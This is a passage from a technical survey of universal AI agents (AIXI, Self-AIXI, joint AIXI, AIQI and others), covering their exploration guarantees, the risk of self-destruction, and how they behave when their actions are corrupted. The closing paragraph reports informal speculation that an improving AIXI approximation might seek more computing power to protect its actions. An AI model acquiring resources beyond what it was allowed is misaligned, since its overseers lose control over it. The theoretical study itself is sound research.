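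The difference is that Lattimore and Hutter's policies fix one action for each history, whereas Inq acts partly at random. If a fixed policy is about to press right for 29 steps, its value is already low before the first press. An agent that chooses at random at each step can avoid this. Suppose left gives reward 1/2 and right gives 0, and the agent presses right with probability 0.01 at every step and left otherwise. Its value is always 0.495, and it completes a given run of 29 right presses with probability 10^(−58). If the probability of pressing right falls slowly enough, for example as 1/log t, the agent's value tends to 1/2 and it still makes infinitely many such runs. It therefore discovers any reward that 29 right presses in a row would release.

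This also explains why the horizon has to be bounded. If the runs must get longer as the agent ages, their probability falls too quickly, and the agent may complete only finitely many of them.

A schedule such as 1/log t would not be enough in every environment, because simple random exploration can miss opportunities that arise more and more rarely. For example, if an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t and an opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, it explores at those steps only once on average in its whole life. Inq instead explores with a probability that rises with how much it expects to learn from bursts of exploration of various lengths. The total amount it can learn is finite, so this probability tends to zero.

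| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's policy | random bursts | weak, in deterministic environments | fixed (geometric discounting) |
| BayesExp | bursts that seek information | weak | grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | acts on one sampled environment at a time | in mean | any |
| Inq | decides at each step whether to seek information | strong | bounded |

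### The agents in a maze

These guarantees apply only in the limit, so an agent that meets them may still behave badly for its first million steps. Aslanides and colleagues ran approximations of several of the agents to see how they behave early on. Most experiments used a maze of 10 by 10 tiles in which the agent could sense only the walls next to it. The agent lost 1 point of reward for each move onto an empty tile and 10 for each collision with a wall. One tile, the dispenser, gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was on it. The agents planned six steps ahead by sampling 600 possible futures, with a discount factor of 0.99. The results are averages over 50 runs.

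The agent modelled on AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps under both priors. One prior left only the dispenser's location uncertain. The other also left the layout and the number of dispensers uncertain, and the agent explored more and collected more reward under this prior. In a larger, 20-by-20-tile maze, the agent settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one. An agent that sought only information found a dispenser by step 36, moved on, and had discovered more than 90% of its maze by step 440.

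Thompson sampling did worse than the AIXI approximation, although only Thompson sampling has an optimality guarantee. It repeatedly picked one possible location for the dispenser, went there and waited. If the location was more than six steps away, the agent couldn't plan far enough ahead to find the way. The gap in performance narrowed when both agents planned ten steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds for each action, because Thompson sampling needs less computation per plan. The theorems assume that an agent can plan as far ahead as its discounting requires, so the experiments are better evidence about the effects of limited planning than about the theorems.

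### What exploration costs in a dangerous world

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* objects to asymptotic optimality itself, because an agent that explores enough to be optimal in every computable environment will also try actions that destroy it.

The theorem applies to any event, such as the destruction of the agent. The event stays accessible if some recognisable situation recurs forever, and in that situation a fixed computable plan of k steps would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. If the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, then with probability one a strongly optimal agent either causes the event or reaches a point after which the event is no longer accessible.

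The proof first shows that the agent tries every such plan infinitely often. Suppose it carried out a plan only n times, although the right situation kept recurring. Some computable environment matches the true one until the agent has carried out the plan n + 1 times, then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both environments, so in the second it would repeatedly pass up nearly maximal reward, which a strongly optimal agent cannot do. It must therefore repeat the plan forever. If each attempt has a 1/1,000 chance of destroying the agent, it survives 10,000 attempts with a probability of about 0.005%, and infinitely many with probability zero.

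The same result applies to a weakly optimal agent for situations that recur on a fixed fraction of steps. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even in environments that offer nearly maximal reward, so the assumption does not protect them.

The agent can escape destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. This might be harmless for a chess program that never had the ability to destroy itself. For an agent acting in the physical world, Cohen, Catt and Hutter regard it as a severe loss of ability, since even a pen gives a person the means to do serious harm. They call such an agent incapacitated. Leike and colleagues had already stated informally that an agent in a world with traps either gets caught in one or is not asymptotically optimal.

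Researchers already knew that agents that achieve sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. The theorem is stronger because it proves the same result for asymptotically optimal agents, and asymptotic optimality is a weaker condition than low regret. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried, and so accepted a small chance of missing out on flying forever.

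### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Mentee is an alternative agent that learns from a mentor. At each step, it either maximises expected reward under its current weights or lets the mentor choose the action. The probability that it defers depends on how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor for various lengths of time. If the effective horizon is bounded, this probability tends to zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

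Catt and his co-authors tested Mentee in a 10 by 10 grid where each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor. It also earned more than BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee let the mentor act on about 7% of the steps.

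How well Mentee learns to act depends on what the mentor tries. In the example with environments A and B, a mentor who knew that A was true would press the right button, and Mentee would learn from it. If the mentor only pressed left, Mentee would learn nothing about the right button and might stay with a reward of 0.02, as AIXI does. Mentee is also not guaranteed to be safe when it acts on its own, because it may misjudge an action that the mentor has never taken. A human mentor might avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger.

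### The case for stopping

One can also conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong requirement. AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. If AIXI stops exploring because the risk outweighs the likely gain, it is doing what Bayes-optimality requires. The paper on curiosity itself calls this behaviour reasonable, given the theorem about destruction.

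Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, although AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment. They add that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. That description fits less well in the example with A and B, where AIXI never becomes more certain which of the two environments it is in. It doesn't explore there because the only available test is too dangerous.

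A Bayes-optimal agent avoids reckless exploration only to the extent that its prior assigns sensible probabilities to the dangers. AIXI with a dogmatic prior is also Bayes-optimal, yet it gives up nearly all the available reward to avoid a punishment for which it has no evidence. An asymptotically optimal agent avoids this failure, but only by testing every threat, including the real ones. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data as possible from relevant sources. For an agent that has stopped exploring, such data would help most if it included the results of actions the agent has not taken itself.

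## Agents that also predict their own actions or returns

AIXI predicts its percepts but not its own actions, and it chooses each action by searching through every possible future. An agent could avoid most of this search by predicting what it will do later, or how much reward will follow, and improving only its next action. But its predictions would then have to account for behaviour that depends on them.

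### The grain of truth

A learner has a grain of truth if its mixture gives positive weight to the hypothesis that describes what happens. The mixture then dominates the truth, and the merging theorem applies. For AIXI, only the true environment has to belong to the class of hypotheses. An agent that predicts its own actions also needs its own policy among the hypotheses. If its policy is incomputable, as AIXI's is, a list of computable policies does not contain it. Adding it to the list changes the agent's predictions, which may change its policy, and the new policy may not be on the list either.

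Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this circularity. Such an oracle reports whether a program outputs 1 with probability above a given number, even if the program itself uses the oracle. A program might query the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. Neither a fixed yes nor a fixed no would be correct, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. If it answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 half of the time, and the answers are consistent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that, for any finite set of outputs, an algorithm can approximate some reflective oracle in the limit. A policy defined from a mixture over the policies computable with such an oracle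 can itself be computable with that oracle.

### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent called Self-AIXI. Besides the mixture ξ over environments, it keeps a mixture ζ over policies. After each of its own actions, it raises the weights ω of the policies that gave the action a high probability. It values an action a by

V^ζ_ξ(ha) = Σ_π Σ_ν ω(π | h) · w(ν | h) · V^π_ν(ha),

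which is the value of taking a once and then behaving as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest value. The improved action becomes part of the history, so ζ gradually learns to predict the improvements as well.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's value under ξ converges, on average, to the optimal value V\*_ξ. In the long run it therefore does as well as AIXI, measured by value under ξ, so a dogmatic prior can mislead it too. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

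The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy has a grain of truth and is "sensible off-policy". The second condition means roughly that a single action away from the usual path can increase the gap between the best value and the predicted value only by a factor smaller than 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor.

An example shows why the grain of truth is not enough. Suppose action a gives a reward of 0.1, and the second of two consecutive presses of b makes every reward 1 from then on. The agent knows this, but ζ gives a weight of 999/1,000 to a policy that always takes a, and only 1/1,000 to the agent's true policy, which would press b again after a first press. With γ = 0.99, a first press of b has a value of 0.99 × (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.1), or about 0.0999. This is slightly less than the 0.1 from staying with a, so the agent stays with a. Both policies predict a on this path, so their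 weights never change, and the agent in effect has a dogmatic prior about itself. The example narrowly violates the extra condition, because one press of b increases the gap by about 1.02% and the limit is 1.01%.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* removes the condition by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability at every step. The agent then sometimes presses b, and ζ learns what the agent does next. With a grain of truth, this version's value in the true environment eventually stays within a small tolerance of the best attainable value. This is a stronger guarantee than the original version had, which was only shown to match AIXI.

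None of this work addresses whether Self-AIXI can repeat a lowest-reward action forever. One can infer that it cannot, if its policy class contains all computable policies, by adapting the proof for AIXI, which compares the value of staying with the value of leaving. Suppose Self-AIXI takes a at every step after step T and sees only blank observations and zero rewards. The class contains a policy that matches the agent's actions up to T and takes a from then on, so ζ comes to predict a forever. Since ξ also comes to predict zeros forever, the value of a tends to zero. The value of another action b does not, because one possible environment pays 1 forever after the first departure from a, regardless of what the agent does afterwards. The value of b therefore stays at or above this environment's starting weight, whatever ζ predicts.

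Self-AIXI must therefore leave a. The argument doesn't require an optimal planner, the extra condition, or even a grain of truth for the agent's own policy. A planner matters only when the reward requires several unusual actions in a row. So the earlier result that AIXI tries every finite string of actions in a world without rewards need not hold for Self-AIXI, which values starting a string only to the extent that ζ predicts it will finish the string.

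### Conditioning on one's own action

A more direct extension uses a single Solomonoff mixture M to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It plans optimally with respect to the forecasts M(e_t | h a_t). Each hypothesis also assigns a probability to the action, so choosing an action changes the hypotheses' weights before any percept arrives.

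Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses, a rich world and a poor world. In the rich world, the agent presses left with probability 0.9, and the reward is 0.6 for left and 0.8 for right. In the poor world, the agent presses right with probability 0.9, and the reward is 0 for left and 0.2 for right. In both worlds, the reward for right is 0.2 higher than for left.

AIXI treats its action as an intervention, which reveals nothing about the world, so it keeps the weights at 1/2 and expects 0.3 from left and 0.5 from right. Joint AIXI conditions on the action. Pressing left would raise the weight of the rich world to 0.9, so it expects 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 from left. Pressing right would lower that weight to 0.1, so it expects 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 from right. If only the next reward counted, AIXI would therefore press right and Joint AIXI would press left.

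An agent can evaluate an action by intervening on it, as causal decision theory recommends, or by conditioning on it, as evidential decision theory recommends. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that the choice matters especially when the agent can learn something about itself from its action. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* gives an example that favours intervening. A parasite makes its hosts more likely to pet cats, so petting a kitten is evidence of infection. An agent that conditions on its action would avoid petting the kitten, even though petting does not cause the infection.

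Another problem is that joint AIXI's own policy lies outside its class of hypotheses. Because joint AIXI lacks this "grain of truth", Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about its actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. They took an environment whose percept copies the agent's action, 0 or 1. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's forecasts assign to all the percepts so far tends to zero, whereas AIXI's mixture always assigns them at least the starting weight of the copying environment. The result for joint AIXI follows from the earlier theorem that M can fail to learn a sequence of doubled bits.

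Normalising M fixes this in deterministic environments, where the predicted probability of the true percepts converges to 1 whatever the actions are. Whether it also does so in stochastic environments is an open question. Joint AIXI may never produce the harmful sequence itself, so the theorem shows that a guarantee is missing, not that the agent behaves badly.

Conditioning on the agent's own actions creates a new difficulty for the argument about lowest-reward actions, because the agent's habits can lower the weight of a hypothesis it has never tested. Suppose that in one hypothesis the agent presses b with probability 1/2 at each step, and b makes every later reward 1. In another, equally likely at first, it presses b with probability 1/1,000 and no action ever earns a reward. If the agent pressed b at the first step, the weight of the rewarding hypothesis would rise to 0.998. If it first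 pressed a twenty times for some other reason and then pressed b, that weight would be only about 0.0005. AIXI's weights would stay at 1/2 in both cases.

One can still infer that joint AIXI leaves a lowest-reward action a whose percepts are fixed. M contains a hypothesis that copies M, including its forecasts of actions, until the agent departs from a after step T, and then gives reward 1 forever. The копy assigns the departure the same probability as M does, so it still has its starting weight w_C afterwards. With geometric discounting, the first reward alone makes leaving worth at least (1 − γ) · w_C. The value of taking a forever tends to zero, because endlessly alternating a and zero reward produces a computable sequence, which M learns to predict. The adversarial failure does not affect this argument, because it requires an incomputable sequence of actions.

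### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps the joint prediction of actions and percepts and supplies the missing grain of truth. Its hypotheses, called universes, assign probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts, and may contain other agents that predict this one. The agent forms a mixture ρ over universes and updates it on both actions and percepts. One version of the agent plans optimally using the forecasts ρ(e | ha). Another optimizes only the current action and uses ρ to predict everything after it, as in Self-AIXI.

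If ρ dominates the true universe, its forecasts of both actions and percepts merge with the truth. This condition is harder to meet than it was for AIXI, because the true universe includes the agent, whose policy depends on ρ. The paper meets it in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new construction called the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. The agent also needs what the paper calls a grain of uncertainty, meaning that ρ gives every possible history and action a positive probability, because conditioning on an action with zero probability is undefined.

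These agents behave differently from ordinary Bayesian ones only if their beliefs about policy and environment are linked, meaning that the weight of a universe is not always the product of a weight for its policy and a weight for its environment. A Solomonoff prior always links them, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. For example, suppose the agent's policy takes 100 bits to describe, and an environment containing a copy of it also takes 100 bits. Describing the policy only once might reduce the total from 200 bits to 110. The upper bound on total log loss would then fall from about 139 nats to 76, though the actual loss may fall by less.

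The links affect choices as well as forecasts. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays once against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the copy makes the same choice. An agent that conditions on its own action expects 2p from cooperating and p + 3(1 − p) from defecting, so it cooperates if p is above 3/4. An agent that treats its action as an intervention always defects, because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does.

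The paper proves that embedded agents with a grain of truth approach a subjective equilibrium in repeated games, in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs. This result is weaker than asymptotic optimality because those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

The paper does not discuss lowest-reward actions. The argument for joint AIXI should carry over if the class contains a universe that copies ρ until the first departure and then gives reward 1 forever. The version that improves one action at a time would also leave, because this universe gives that reward whatever the agent does after departing. A grain of uncertainty alone would not be enough, because it ensures that the agent can consider leaving, but not that any universe in which it leaves gives a reward.

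### Predicting returns

*A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts returns rather than percepts or actions. The return of a step is the discounted, normalised sum of the next H rewards, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M (here M is a whole number, not the mixture). Each hypothesis gives the probability of each possible return after a history and an action. The agent averages the hypotheses' predictions to compute the expected return of every action. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest expected return, and otherwise it picks an action at random.

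The return of a step is known only after all H rewards have arrived. AIQI therefore uses N separate mixtures, each used for every N-th step, with N at least H. When a mixture makes its next forecast, all its earlier returns are complete.

AIQI's grain-of-truth condition requires each mixture to contain the true distribution of returns when AIQI itself acts in the true environment. This condition is also circular, and reflective oracles again resolve the circularity. Under this condition, AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability one its value eventually stays within ε of the best attainable value. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem holds with M = 10,000, H = 917, N = 1,307 and one random choice per 10,000 steps on average.

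The proof proceeds in three steps.

1. The forecasts of returns merge with the truth along the agent's path. With |A| possible actions, the agent takes any given sequence of k actions with probability at least (τ/|A|)^k. Forecasts therefore also become accurate after short detours, since a large error there would show up as an error on the path.
2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest forecast, so after any such detour it loses little by its choice of the next action.
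3. The total shortfall at one step is at most the loss from the next action plus γ times the expected shortfall one step later. Applying this inequality L times leaves a sum of small losses and a remainder of at most γ^L.

Random exploration thus replaces the extra condition that Self-AIXI needed. But the theorem gives no useful time limit. With these parameters and two actions, the proof involves detours of about 390 actions, and a particular detour may have a probability of only 10^(−1,677). Constant exploration also exposes AIQI to the risk of destruction described earlier.

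AIQI cannot repeat a lowest-reward action forever, because at each step it picks an action at random with probability τ. With two actions and τ = 1/10,000, these random choices alone make it leave after 20,000 steps on average. This happens even without a planner or a hypothesis under which leaving earns more reward.

One can infer that the agent would escape the lowest reward even without exploration. Suppose it takes action a forever after some step and every return is 0. A hypothesis that predicts a return of 0 for a and the highest possible return for b makes no mistakes after that step, so its weight stays above some positive number, and so does the expected return of b. The expected return of a tends to zero because the class also contains the hypothesis "always 0". The agent would therefore eventually choose b. Neither hypothesis depends on the observations, so the argument works even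 when no program generates them. That case remained unresolved for AIXI.

Rounding makes a small enough reward count as zero. If M is 10,000 and action a gives a reward of 0.00005 at every press, every return rounds down to 0. AIQI without exploration would therefore stop taking this action under every prior that contains the two hypotheses, whereas a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep taking it.

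AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from another policy's data. Suppose that only two consecutive presses of the right button bring a reward, and that the data come from a policy that always presses left after right. AIQI learns that pressing right leads to no reward, because it predicts the returns of the policy that produced the data. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that AIQI can fail this way even when some policy could learn to act optimally from the same data. AIXI succeeds whenever such a policy exists.

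### When the executed action is not the chosen one

AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value from the start. This definition does not specify what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen. The usual extension takes the recorded actions as given and acts optimally from there. Cole Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has played badly.

This extension can leave the agent stuck at the lowest reward if something interferes with its actions. Suppose the right button gives a reward of 1 and the left button gives 0, but someone has swapped the wires. The agent chooses right, the machine presses left, and the agent records "left, reward 0". This record is no evidence against choosing right, so the agent can go on choosing right and receiving 0 forever. The proof that AIXI leaves a lowest-reward action does not apply here, because it assumes that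 the chosen action and the recorded action are the same.

Wyeth's off-policy version ignores the recorded actions. It recomputes which action AIXI would have taken at each step from the percepts alone, and continues as if it had taken those actions. In the example, it infers that it chose "right" and received a reward of 0, so it can learn that "left" is better.

Let f be a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, given the intended action and the history. Let μ_f be the environment μ with this corruption built in, so that it takes intended actions as its inputs. He proves that the off-policy version, acting through f in μ, produces every string of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI in μ_f, and that the two have the same value. If μ and f are computable, μ_f belongs to AIXI's class, and the agent can learn about the corruption as it learns about any other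 feature of its environment.

The result about lowest-reward actions therefore also applies to intended actions. If the percepts that follow an intended action have a computable distribution, the off-policy version cannot keep choosing that action forever while it receives only the lowest reward. The weaknesses carry over too, so a dogmatic prior about μ_f can still keep the agent making a poor choice.

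AIXI's hypotheses cannot state that it runs on a computer, so Wyeth wanted to find out whether it would destroy the one it runs on. He argues informally that if engineers tampered with the computer in harmless ways, the agent would learn which physical events corrupt its actions, and could infer that crushing the computer would corrupt them permanently. A physical agent would only approximate AIXI, and its approximation would improve with more computing power. Wyeth suggests that as it improved, the agent might treat its earlier mistakes as corruption and seek more computing power to prevent more of them, but he has not been able to prove this.
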